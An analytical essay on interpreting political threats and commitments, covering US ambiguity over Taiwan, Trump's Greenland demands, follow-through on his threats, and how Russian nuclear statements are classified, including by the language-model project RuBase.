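The Council on Foreign Relations took the repetition as a real change of policy, an "embrace of strategic clarity". It was more worried by Biden's remark in the *60 Minutes* interview that Taiwan makes its "own judgments" about independence. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, denied any change, saying that Biden would announce a new policy if he wanted one and had not done so (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). Biden's remarks to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2023 support Sullivan's denial. According to an official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Background and US Relations* (2025), Biden told Xi that the United States did not support independence and took no position on how the dispute should end, provided it ended peacefully.

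Biden and his staff may instead have mixed their messages on purpose, with the president warning China while officials preserved the formal policy. Two months before the *60 Minutes* interview, Sullivan said that a "creative tension within the policy" had helped keep the peace for decades, The Japan Times (2022) reported. After the interview, Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, refused to describe the clarification as "walking back" Biden's words, according to ScheerPost's *White House Official Says Biden’s Comments on Defending Taiwan ‘Speak for Themselves’* (2022). Neither comment shows that anyone planned the mixture, because officials would defend it in much the same terms if Biden had surprised them. This explanation is also hard to test, because another promise and another denial would both seem to confirm it.

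Biden probably meant what he said about his own intentions, while his government did not change the formal policy. If so, his statements were useful evidence of what he would do, but only until he left office in January 2025.

Beijing's response does not show which explanation its leaders believed, because China would have had reason to protest against a slip, a new policy or a deliberate mixture. After the Tokyo statement, China's foreign ministry said that the United States should not defend Taiwan's independence. After the fourth statement, a spokeswoman urged Washington to honour its leaders' commitment not to support independence, as CBS News' *A bristling China says Biden remarks on Taiwan "severely violate" U.S. policy* (2022) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Chinese officials to connect Biden's words with similar remarks by other American politicians and conclude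 that a coordinated shift was under way.

### Trump's statements in 2026

President Trump has declined to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan, a question Biden answered. When Xi asked him at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump replied, "I don't talk about it," according to 2paragraphs' *Trump Says He Dodged Xi’s China-Taiwan Question* (2026).

Trump's other remarks suggested reluctance. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as telling Fox News that he was not looking for Taiwan to "go independent" and for Americans to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". He wanted both Taiwan and China to "cool down". He was also holding back a $14 billion arms package for the island and said "It depends on China," as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026).

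Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail". In June his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress that "we don't consult with the Chinese" about such sales and that American policy had not changed. In 1982 President Reagan had assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about these sales. Trump also did not rule out calling Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, which Beijing had warned him against.

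Xi visited the White House in September. Trump said afterwards that they had not spent much time on Taiwan, and that Xi "understands very much how I feel". According to China's account, Xi urged the United States to keep to the "correct position of opposing" independence, which would be stronger than Washington's traditional position. The Trump administration had not commented on this by 20 October. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister had concluded that American policy was unchanged. *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026) also linked the near-silence to continuity in American policy and to the delicacy of the subject. However, silence is weak evidence of continuity, since Trump would also have had reason to say little if he was still bargaining.

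The summit also produced an ambiguous joke. According to the American ambassador, David Perdue, Trump asked Xi whether China would like to buy American weapons too. *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026) reports that the White House made light of the idea. The exchange is informative even if no such sale is expected, because Perdue said Trump had presented the sales to Taiwan as routine business.

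Officials under both presidents have repeated that policy is unchanged, whether the president had just promised to fight or had complained about how far away Taiwan is. An advisory system should therefore treat that statement as almost no evidence of what a president would do. If officials ever failed to repeat it, the omission would be more informative.

### Takaichi's remark and China's reaction

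Japan's leaders have usually been vague too. At the Tokyo press conference in 2022, a reporter asked Prime Minister Kishida what the Americans wanted Japan to do if war broke out over Taiwan. Kishida answered that both countries' positions were unchanged.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was more specific on 7 November 2025, when she told an opposition lawmaker in parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan involving warships could become a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Japan's 2015 security laws allow its forces to fight in support of another country in such a situation, even if nobody has attacked Japan.

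China treated the remark as a threat to intervene. It demanded a retraction, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. Takaichi refused to retract the remark and said it fitted Japan's existing position, but she also said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future.

Takaichi had described a situation in which Japan could lawfully fight, a weaker statement than Biden's "Yes" when asked whether the United States would. Yet China punished Japan economically and answered Biden mainly with protests. One possible reason is that Takaichi used a term with legal consequences and no official restored the vagueness. But China may also have found Japan easier to punish, or wanted to discourage other governments from following its example. The sanctions show that China was willing to accept some losses to object, but they do not prove that Chinese leaders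 thought Japan had decided to fight. An AI system that recorded Takaichi's statement as a Japanese commitment would be adopting Beijing's public interpretation.

### Baliga and Sjöström's model

Takaichi's experience suggests one drawback of being specific. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) identifies another. It models a big power deciding whether to attack a small country that may secretly have acquired advanced weapons. One of its examples is Saddam Hussein in the late 1990s. Iraq had no such weapons then, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought certainty would embolden his enemies.

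In the model, the big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small country is likely enough to be unarmed. The model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that there is a slight chance the small country's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. A normal leader with weapons may therefore not reveal them, because the big power could mistake that leader for a crazy one and attack.

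Suppose half of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 40 percent are opportunists and 10 percent are hawks (these figures are also invented). A weapons programme costs the small country 2 and succeeds half the time, and the weapons would be worth 20 in a war. If everyone can see the result, the small country faces a 50 percent chance of attack when unarmed and 10 percent when armed, so it always tries to arm. Since half of its attempts fail, its overall chance of attack is 30 percent.

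If the country keeps the result secret, arming no longer changes the chance of an attack. The programme is then worth its cost of 2 only if that chance exceeds 20 percent, because 0.5 × 20 × 0.20 = 2. The country arms just often enough to keep the opportunists in doubt. If most of them are only weakly tempted, the chance of an attack settles at 20 percent, so secrecy leads to both fewer weapons and fewer attacks. But some opportunists will attack a country that turns out to be armed. And if weapons are cheap enough, the country always arms anyway, so secrecy only causes mistakes.

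Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power's leader first send a message that doesn't itself change either side's payoffs. When hawks are rare enough, opportunists, who fall between doves and hawks, demand inspections, while doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message. Neither doves nor hawks need to know whether the small country is armed, and both would prefer that it was not. The friendliest messages therefore come from both the most peaceful and the most aggressive leaders, so an advisory system that scored messages by tone could not tell these leaders apart.

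The comparison with Taiwan is only an analogy, because Saddam was hiding a fact that inspectors could have checked, whereas Washington is vague about a future decision that its leaders may not have made. In both cases, doubt can replace something more burdensome, weapons in the model and a binding promise in the case of Taiwan.

### The argument for a clear promise

Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* argues for clarity using a three-round game. The United States announces what it will do if China attacks, China decides whether to attack, and the United States then fights or does nothing. The worst plan is to announce a weak commitment and then fight, because the announcement invites an attack and the response turns it into a war between two great powers. Critics have long blamed such vagueness for helping to cause the First World War. Benson's *Constructing International Security*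 recounts that in July 1914 Britain's foreign minister would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn’t Working to Deter China on Taiwan* adds that American vagueness discourages allies from committing themselves, since each waits for others to take on the burden.

The reply is that the game assumes Washington already knows in the first round what it will do in the third. The argument is strong if Washington knows it would fight, but if it has not decided, a clear promise might be a bluff. The audience cost of breaking the promise would not guarantee that a later president kept it. A promise could also remove Taiwan's reason for caution. The Council on Foreign Relations would deal with this by making the promise void if Taiwan provoked a crisis by declaring independence. That condition is sensible, but governments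 would argue about what counts as provocation, so some vagueness would remain.

### Reporting a question that is still open

Any government in the region will eventually ask its advisers whether the United States would defend Taiwan. The best answer is a range of probabilities for each of several situations. The figures below are invented and show only what such an answer could look like.

| If China... | Chance that American forces fight |
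|---|---|
| invades without a declaration of independence | 50–75% |
| invades after Taiwan declares independence | 25–50% |
| blockades the island | 30–60% |
| seizes a small outlying island | 10–30% |

A single figure for "an attack" would average these rows, so it would fall if China switched its plans from invasion to blockade, even though nothing had changed in Washington. The estimates are given as ranges because no past case closely resembles a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and nobody knows enough to justify an exact figure such as "62 percent."

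Forcing the answer into one label does more damage. A reader told "The United States will defend Taiwan" would put the probability of a US defense above 90 percent, the level at which a declaration of independence began to look safe in the earlier example. A reader told "The United States is bluffing" would put it below 25 percent, where an attack began to look safe. The evidence supports neither conclusion, so either label would overstate it.

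People also add their own descriptions when they retell a statement. Israel National News reported that Sullivan had "clarified that the president misspoke" in the *60 Minutes* interview, but BNN Bloomberg quotes Sullivan describing Biden as a "direct and straightforward person" who had answered a hypothetical question. A system should therefore store the question, the answer and the official follow-up separately, and mark "misspoke" as a news outlet's description.

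The probabilities should change as new evidence arrives. In the Associated Press's *Trump keeps the door open to a call with Taiwan’s president*, the China analyst Craig Singleton says the real test is whether and when the arms package moves. The package was still on hold in late September. Its approval would raise the probabilities somewhat, though selling weapons is a much smaller step than fighting. A crisis could change them more. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* points out that a challenge can alter the value of the commitment it tests, so a president who would rather not fight for Taiwan today might decide after an attack that abandoning it would be worse than fighting.

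## American statements on acquiring Greenland, 2019 to 2026

President Trump's statements about Greenland are easier to compare with his government's actions than American statements about defending Taiwan, which nobody can check unless China attacks. Over seven years, the Greenland statements led to visits, tariff threats, negotiations and finally a signed agreement. Greenland has about 60,000 inhabitants and is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States.

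### The proposal of 2019

In August 2019 newspapers reported that Trump wanted the United States to buy Greenland, and he confirmed his interest. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it "an absurd discussion". Greenland's government said the island was open for business but not for sale. Trump then called off a planned visit to Denmark.

A careful reader had grounds to treat the proposal as more than a joke. Trump had been raising the idea since late 2018, and he canceled a visit to Denmark after it refused to sell, which he would have had little reason to do if he were only joking. The United States had also secretly offered to buy the island in 1946. But Congress had set aside no money for a purchase, and the Danish constitution did not allow a sale. On this evidence, the proposal was probably a trial balloon.

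Denmark refused to sell Greenland to the United States in 1946 but signed a defence agreement in 1951 that let American forces operate there. This suggested that a new demand for ownership could also end in a deal on bases, though one precedent is weak evidence.

### How a trial balloon works

A leader who floats a trial balloon uses the reactions to judge how much trouble pursuing the idea would cause, and keeps the idea informal enough to drop without embarrassment. If other governments, voters and markets barely react, the idea looks low-risk, and the leader may assign officials to it. If they react badly, the leader can abandon it or return with a smaller request.

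The reaction therefore affects the decision, which makes the decision harder to forecast. Suppose a leader suggests buying an island. The purchase is worth between 0 and 100 to the leader, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. The downside of pursuing it is 20 if the island's owner stays quiet and 80 if the owner organises opposition. The leader goes ahead whenever the value exceeds the downside, so the chance of going ahead is 80 percent after silence and 20 percent after opposition.

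Suppose the owner's foreign ministry organises opposition only if its advisory system puts the chance above 50 percent. If the system forecasts 20 percent, the ministry stays quiet and the chance becomes 80 percent. If it forecasts 80 percent, the ministry objects and the chance falls to 20 percent. No single number is correct, and a forecast of "not serious" is more likely to be false because the ministry acts on it. The system should instead give the chance for each response the ministry could make.

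The system's accuracy is also harder to measure. If the system warns ten times that a purchase is 80 percent likely and the ministry objects each time, leaders will go ahead about twice instead of eight times. The system will look badly overconfident, although its warnings prevented about six purchases.

These figures apply only to a leader who is still undecided. Opposition will not stop a leader who has already decided, and it may provoke one who wants a quarrel.

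### From "absolute necessity" to tariffs

In December 2024, a month before returning to office, Trump called American ownership and control of Greenland "an absolute necessity". In January 2025 he declined to rule out military or economic force and threatened Denmark with high tariffs. Others also began to act on the idea. His son visited the island, a Republican congressman introduced a bill to authorise negotiations, and Vice President JD Vance went uninvited to the American base at Pituffik, where he criticised Denmark's record.

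By then the idea was clearly more than a passing remark, but visits and an unpassed bill require little commitment. Denmark responded with measures that would be useful whatever Trump intended. It announced 14.6 billion kroner for Arctic defence and led a NATO exercise in Greenland with more than 550 soldiers. In December 2025 Trump appointed a special envoy to Greenland, and Danish military intelligence for the first time described the United States as a potential security threat.

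The crisis came to a head the following month.

| January 2026 | Washington | Denmark and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The White House declines to rule out military action | Frederiksen rejects any takeover |
| 14 | Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio hold talks at the White House | Danish and Greenlandic ministers attend and agree to a working group |
| 15 | | France announces that it will send more forces to Greenland |
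| 17 | Trump threatens eight European countries with tariffs of up to 25 percent | Thousands protest in Copenhagen and Nuuk, Greenland's capital |
| 19 | | Denmark announces "a substantial number" of additional troops |
| 20 | Trump says "there can be no going back" | |
| 21 | Trump rules out force, then drops the tariffs | |

After the White House talks, a senior Danish official said that a "fundamental disagreement" remained (Ciobanu and Finley, 2026). A careful reader on 20 January would have thought the tariffs fairly likely, because Trump had named the countries and the rate. An invasion looked much less likely, because the publicly reported troop movements to the island were by Denmark and its allies, and the United States had only about 150 personnel there. In a YouGov poll, 8 percent of Americans supported an invasion and 73 percent opposed one, so backing down would have done Trump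 little political harm at home.

### Why Trump withdrew the tariffs

On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he did not intend to use force. After talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he announced "the framework of a future deal" and said he would not impose the tariffs, according to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026). Reason's *War Hawks' 'Credibility' Obsession Makes America Less Credible* contrasts this with his statement the day before that there was "no going back". The tariff threat had been unusually specific, but he withdrew it after four days.

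European resistance may have changed Trump's mind. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg in an article carried by NDTV that the Europeans "stood firm" and prepared a retaliation package. But American stocks and Treasury bonds had also plunged that week, and leading Republicans opposed the threats. These pressures came within days of each other, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

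Trump may also have demanded ownership mainly to get something else. Reason quotes his 1987 book, *The Art of the Deal*, on the advantages of being "a little wild", and describes his method as creating fear and letting the other side propose an alternative. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) reported the day after the reversal that American negotiators wanted to remove all limits on US forces there. The existing agreement required the United States to consult Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes.

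The Europeans also made it easier for Trump to retreat. Moulson (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promising to protect Greenland from Russia and welcoming talks that respected Danish sovereignty. According to a Reuters source cited in ArcticToday's *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal* (2026), Rutte and Trump discussed banning Chinese and Russian investment on the island. Both proposals addressed the security worries Trump had given as his reason for wanting Greenland.

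### Whether Trump "got Greenland"

At a NATO summit in July 2026, Trump said again that American control of Greenland would be better than Danish control. An August article in The Washington Post, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump keeps making threats. Washington and the world have stopped flinching* (2026), described Europe's reaction as a "collective sigh" and said the January framework had produced no major change. That judgement was soon out of date. On 7 September the EU signed a declaration with Denmark and Greenland on their relations (Council of the European Union, *Joint Declaration by the European Union*, 2026). On 18 September Trump announced an agreement that he said gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland".

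The text the three governments signed on 22 September is narrower. It reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and Greenland's right to self-determination, and bars countries outside NATO from setting up bases unless the parties agree otherwise. It has no end date. *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (Percival, 2026) reports that the United States may expand Pituffik and establish two more defence areas, subject to technical arrangements that all sides accept. Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's approved it on 19 November by 109 to none.

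On 26 November Trump told reporters, "we got Greenland." Danish officials called this inaccurate. He had said something similar on Fox News earlier that month, and a host explained that he meant a military agreement. The remark could be a boast about the bases or a sign that he still wants the island. The signed text shows what the United States has obtained, but not what Trump wants.

How well a forecast from January did depends on the question it answered.

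| Question in January 2026 | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will the United States take Greenland by force? | No |
| Will Denmark give up sovereignty? | No |
| Will Trump impose the tariffs he announced over Greenland? | No |
| Will the United States gain wider military rights there? | Yes |

An AI system that had filed the whole matter under "bluff" would have been right about the first three and unprepared for the fourth.

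### How often Trump carries out his threats

The best count of how often Trump follows through on his threats covers tariffs. Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations dating from the November 2024 election to 25 January 2026 (Treasury & Risk, 2026). Trump had followed through on about a quarter (roughly 12) and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43 percent (21). The rest fell in between. He tended to retreat from the most dramatic threats, especially those that would have raised American tariffs sharply or endangered the trade truce with China.

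This count mixes investigations with threats, and threats Trump had abandoned with threats still pending. He also sometimes withdrew a threat after declaring a win, and he withdrew the Greenland tariffs after Europe had prepared to retaliate. If governments stop preparing because three quarters of his threats seem to come to nothing, he may carry out more of them.

Counts of military threats are less exact. *The bully's pulpit*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, compares lists of Trump's threats and uses of force from both his terms up to May 2025. The large majority of threats did not lead to force. Those that did usually followed a recent provocation, had a limited objective and carried little risk of a wider war. ECFR concluded that attacks on Iran, Denmark or Mexico were unlikely, but the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

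Lists of countries do not establish how often Trump carries out his threats of force. PolitiFact found that he had struck seven countries in his second term by the start of the war with Iran. TRT World lists seven other places, including Greenland, that he had threatened to strike or declined to rule out striking. The seven countries struck are 50 percent of the 14 places, but this is not a follow-through rate, because Trump has also used force without threatening it first and because declining to rule out a strike is much weaker than threatening one.

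Territorial demands are rarer still. Besides Greenland, Trump has suggested taking control of Canada, the Panama Canal and the Gaza Strip, and the United States has annexed none of the four. Four cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such demands lead to annexation, and the Greenland agreement shows that a failed demand for territory can still produce a substantial concession.

### Discounting the threats: Venezuela

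By the summer of 2026 many governments had adopted the traders' slogan "TACO", for "Trump always chickens out". "We don't take them so seriously anymore," said Brando Benifei, who chairs the European Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. But an EU diplomat, speaking to The Washington Post, warned that Trump "doesn't always chicken out".

Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, had made a similar assumption. The United States had threatened to attack if he did not resign. On 3 January 2026, after months of growing military pressure (Kinnard and Price, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*, 2026), American forces attacked Caracas and captured him. People close to Maduro told The New York Times that he repeatedly said the Americans would not dare attack Caracas, and that in late December he thought he still had time to negotiate (*The Fall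 of a Strongman*, 2026).

According to an intelligence report described in *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (Barráez, 2026), the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, warned on 28 December that the United States might attack, and recommended cancelling Christmas leave and reinforcing military units. Maduro refused. He was sure the American deployment was only meant to put pressure on him, and said intermediaries had guaranteed there would be no attack on him or on state institutions. Two of his closest allies added that cancelling leave would alarm the armed forces and might encourage a revolt.

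A former Venezuelan officer also said that Cuban intelligence had convinced the government that an attack would never come, according to Latin Times. All these accounts appeared after the raid, when insiders had reason to blame Maduro or one another, but in all of them he thought the threat was a bluff.

Maduro's confidence may even have made the attack more likely. In the weeks before the raid, he danced on state television to a recording that repeated "No crazy war". TheWrap's *Maduro’s ‘Regular Public Dancing’ Was a Factor in Trump’s Decision to Strike* summarises a New York Times report that the dancing convinced some American officials he was mocking their threats. The build-up had begun long before, so the dancing can hardly have caused the operation. But a leader who publicly treats a threat as a bluff makes it more embarrassing for the other side to back down.

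### Discounting the threats: Iran

At first glance, Iran's leaders seem to have made the same mistake before the war that began on 28 February 2026. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence official as saying that they "were arrogant and thought he wouldn't take action." Axios cautioned that its account relied largely on American and allied officials and that independent sources could not immediately verify it.

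Reports from before the attack suggest the opposite. On 23 February, Ahram Online's *Iran steps up succession and military plans amid Trump war threats* (2026) relayed a New York Times account, based on senior Iranian officials, that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered plans for war and for his own assassination, and had named four layers of replacements for the posts he controlled. Annahar's *Iran’s supreme leader’s inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios* cited the New York Times as reporting that Tehran assumed strikes were "inevitable and imminent" and had placed its forces on the highest alert. These accounts are stronger evidence of what Iran believed, because the officials gave them before anyone knew the outcome.

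Iran's leaders seem to have misjudged the timing of the attack. According to Hvylya, which drew partly on The New York Times, they did not expect a daylight attack, and senior officials saw no need to meet in a bunker that Saturday morning. Khamenei had told associates that he would rather die at his compound than go into hiding, so his presence there is poor evidence that he thought Trump was bluffing.

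Planned negotiations may have reassured them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides were due to meet again in Geneva the following week. But Israel had also attacked in June 2025 a few days before scheduled talks, and Trump had joined that campaign two days after saying he would take up to two weeks to decide. An advisory system with access to this record should have treated another date for talks as very weak evidence of safety.

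Visible military preparations were better evidence. On 10 February, *Anticipating Possible US Strikes on Iran* (2026), by ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises, noted that the United States was sending more forces to the region than during the war of June 2025. The United States evacuated its embassy staff in Israel the day before the attack, according to Axios' *6 ways Trump escalated military force in his second term* (2026).

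### One base rate or several

A single base rate for all of Trump's threats would have been misleading in all three cases. The table below shows why, using an invented archive of one leader's 100 threats. The last column adjusts for small samples by adding two imaginary cases to each row at the overall rate of 20 percent.

| Kind of threat | Made | Carried out | Rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
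| Tariffs | 60 | 15 | 25% | 25% |
| Force, without a large build-up | 25 | 1 | 4% | 5% |
| Force, with a large build-up | 5 | 4 | 80% | 63% |
| Taking territory | 10 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| All threats | 100 | 20 | 20% | |

An adviser who used the overall rate would overestimate the danger of most military threats and badly underestimate the danger of the few that came with a large build-up. Tariff threats are so numerous that they would largely determine the estimated risk of war.

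Sorting threats by how much carrying them out would hurt the leader also helps, but less reliably. Bloomberg Economics and ECFR both found that Trump tended to retreat from the threats that would have hurt him most. The war with Iran was a damaging exception, and Trump may have expected it to hurt him less than it did. An advisory system therefore has to estimate the damage the leader expects, which is harder than estimating the actual damage.

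Analysts need to define the categories in advance, or they will be tempted to call a build-up "large" only if a war followed. They also need to keep the categories few, because each further split leaves fewer cases in each one. For Trump's statements, the most useful divisions are by subject and by visible military preparation. These would have classed war over Greenland in January 2026 as unlikely, and war with Venezuela and Iran as likely, without requiring analysts to decide whether the president generally means what he says.

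## Russian nuclear statements since 2022 and the systems that classify them

Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in its war against Ukraine, so analysts have no record from which to estimate how often it carries out its nuclear threats, as they do for President Trump's tariff threats, some of which he has carried out. Researchers have instead sorted Russian statements by type, and some now use language models to do it.

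The number of Russian nuclear threats since 2022 depends on what counts as a threat. Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, counted 135 "nuclear threats" between the invasion in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, argued that most of these were symbolic gestures or frightening reminders of Russia's arsenal. He found at least one serious episode, in September and October 2022, when there were signs that the Russian military might be preparing to use nuclear weapons.

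### Perkovich's four types

George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, divides frightening words and actions into four types.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allusion (words) | A reminder of nuclear weapons and the damage they do, with no specific or imminent threat | Putin remarks before the invasion that Russia is a leading nuclear power |
| Expressed threat (words) | An official statement, backed by actions, that the country may soon use nuclear weapons unless an opponent meets a demand | Putin's speech of 21 September 2022 |
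| Gesture (action) | A change in nuclear forces that the country wants others to notice | France sends two extra nuclear-armed submarines to sea in March 2022 |
| Preparation (action) | A step toward actually using nuclear weapons soon | Soldiers take warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles (hypothetical) |

Analysts then combine the words, the actions and the circumstances into what Perkovich calls an assessed threat. They ask a series of questions, and the more answers are yes, the graver the threat. For words, Perkovich suggests asking whether the leader who can order a launch made or endorsed the statement, whether it contains a clear demand, whether the country's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the country has to act immediately. For actions, analysts ask whether the step was secret, hard to detect and rare, whether it involved nuclear weapons, and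 whether it suits an attack better than an effort to protect the forces.

Few of these questions have a clear yes-or-no answer, so Perkovich suggests answering them with colours from white to dark red, with grey for missing information. An AI advisory system needs the grey category because a database that allows only yes or no will tend to record missing information as a no.

Perkovich applies the questions to two episodes. On 27 February 2022 Putin put his nuclear forces on a "special regime of combat duty". According to ICDS's *Russia’s Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), the phrase matched nothing in Russia's published doctrine. Perkovich classes the order as an allusion with a gesture, not an urgent threat.

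The second episode, in September 2022, was more dangerous. Ukraine was routing Russian forces when Putin said that if anyone threatened Russia's territory, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us", and added that he was not bluffing. American agencies also intercepted Russian military communications, and told President Biden that there was up to a 50 percent chance of nuclear use if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt.

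A summary that drops those conditions exaggerates the danger. If the chance of such a collapse was 20 percent (an invented figure), that scenario added at most 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Because the estimate was conditional, the absence of a nuclear strike does not discredit it, as Ukraine never came close to retaking Crimea that autumn.

There is little public evidence of physical preparation. Perkovich writes that officials relied on secret intelligence they have not described in detail, and that he has heard only vague hints of activity around shorter-range nuclear weapons. His chart for the episode shows how the assessment would look if such activity took place.

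A government wants others to see its gestures but has reason to hide real preparations. Software that reads only public statements and announced exercises therefore relies on evidence that the government chose to release. It can partly correct for this by also recording what other governments detected. In nearly all the other cases that the media reported as Russian nuclear threats, Western officials said they had seen no preparations.

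### The SWP and Prague categories

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the Peace Research Center Prague have built a larger collection. *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* (Horovitz and Smetana, 2026) describes more than 400 statements and actions by Russia and the West between autumn 2021 and January 2025. Human researchers sorted them into eight categories for each side.

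| Code | What Russia does |
|---|---|
| R1 | Repeats its existing nuclear doctrine |
| R2 | Sets a new condition for using nuclear weapons, usually in the form "if you do this, we will do that" |
| R3 | Acts instead of speaking, for instance with a nuclear exercise or a missile test |
| R4 | Hints at a future change of policy, such as resuming nuclear tests |
| R5 | Formally changes its policy, for instance by revising its doctrine |
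| R6 | Warns that events could get out of control, without declaring an intention to use nuclear weapons |
| R7 | Blames the West for its own nuclear measures |
| R8 | Tries to lower the tension |

Peace Research Center Prague's *New working paper* (2025) classifies most Russian signals as R6. Perkovich would call many of them allusions. Western officials mostly tried to deter nuclear use and calm the situation, and largely avoided making nuclear threats themselves.

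Horovitz and Smetana say their collection is not exhaustive and leaves out secret assessments and private diplomacy unless journalists later revealed them. They also note that treating "the West" as one actor hides disagreements among allies. The coding also requires judgement. In his speech on the morning of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "that you have never faced in your history". Horovitz and Smetana offer this as a good example of R2, a coercive condition, while PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn* calls it an "explicit allusion". Putin did not mention nuclear weapons in that sentence, so a keyword search might miss it.

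The project's public dashboard could also mislead software. It gives each signal an intensity from 1 to 8, with higher numbers supposed to mean more escalation. If these are just the category numbers, as the matching range suggests, a Russian promise to keep the war non-nuclear would score 8 and a new nuclear ultimatum would score 2. Developers who use the dataset should treat the codes as labels and not do arithmetic with them.

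### How RuBase processes 250,000 documents

The research project RuBase uses language models to do this kind of classification on a much larger scale. In March 2026, Adam Stulberg of Georgia Tech and Stephan De Spiegeleire of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) presented its work on Russian "red lines", the limits that Moscow warns others not to cross. Georgia Tech's *Applying AI to Decipher Putin's Red Lines* describes the steps.

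1. Automated tools collected about 250,000 documents from 36 official Russian sources, including the Kremlin's website, government agencies and Telegram channels.
2. A language model scanned the documents in segments and flagged those that might contain a red-line statement or a nuclear threat.
3. The system labelled each flagged passage along about 30 dimensions, such as its source, target, theme and intensity.
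4. Human researchers checked the classifications throughout the process.
5. This left 1,924 red-line statements and 357 nuclear-threat statements, which the team combined with about 30 datasets on matters such as fighting, sanctions and military aid.
6. A neural network then looked for patterns across 210 weekly snapshots of the combined data.

With thousands of labelled passages, a team can check how typical the six vivid threats are that an analyst remembers and might build a theory on. Separating red-line statements from nuclear threats is also useful. According to the presentation, red-line statements tend to be formulaic and follow Western political decisions or military aid. Nuclear threats correlate more strongly with Ukrainian military action, especially attacks on Russian territory, and seem to carry more weight.

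### The missing error rates

A ministry relying on these labels would need to know how often they are wrong. Georgia Tech reports "rigorous quality-control checks" but no error rates. The programme for a Paris workshop that RuBase (2026) held later the same month gives none either, and no separate validation study seems to be public. The programme also mentions more than 50,000 statements, while Georgia Tech reports 250,000 documents, and it is unclear whether the two figures count the same thing.

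A filter's errors matter more when the documents it looks for are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 400 of the 250,000 documents contain a nuclear threat, and that a filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 360 real threats and about 2,500 harmless documents. People who check the flagged documents can discard the false alarms, but they never see the 40 threats the filter missed. Those 40 are among some 247,000 rejected documents, or about one in 6,200, so someone who read 1,000 rejected documents would probably find none and might conclude that the filter misses nothing.

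A high rate of agreement between the software and a human expert can also mislead. *IAA in the LLM Era* (2025), a university lecture on checking labels, illustrates this with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two labellers agree on 82 percent of passages, kappa is 0.64 when half the passages are positive but only 0.07 when one in a hundred is positive.

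HCSS's *A Militarily Regenerated Russia as a Future Threat to NATO?*, an earlier RuBase study carried out under an agreement with the Dutch army, openly acknowledges such uncertainty. It describes its method as experimental and its findings as illustrative examples, not validated conclusions. The red-line work may have had better checks. But HCSS already invites governments to use RuBase in planning and decision-making in its *Russia Knowledge Database*, and the Paris programme advertises "early warning signal detection", so buyers should first ask for the miss rate.

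### What the timing of red-line talk can show

RuBase reports with 99.9 percent confidence that Russian red-line statements mostly follow Western actions rather than precede them. This confidence figure applies only to the order of events and does not measure how likely it is that Russia is bluffing.

In a long war, Russian statements can seem to follow Western announcements purely by chance. If Western governments announced some new measure in four weeks out of five, about 80 percent of Russian statements made at random times would fall in a week with such an announcement. The finding is meaningful only if the link is stronger than chance would produce. The team's test may have allowed for this, but Georgia Tech's account does not explain how the test worked.

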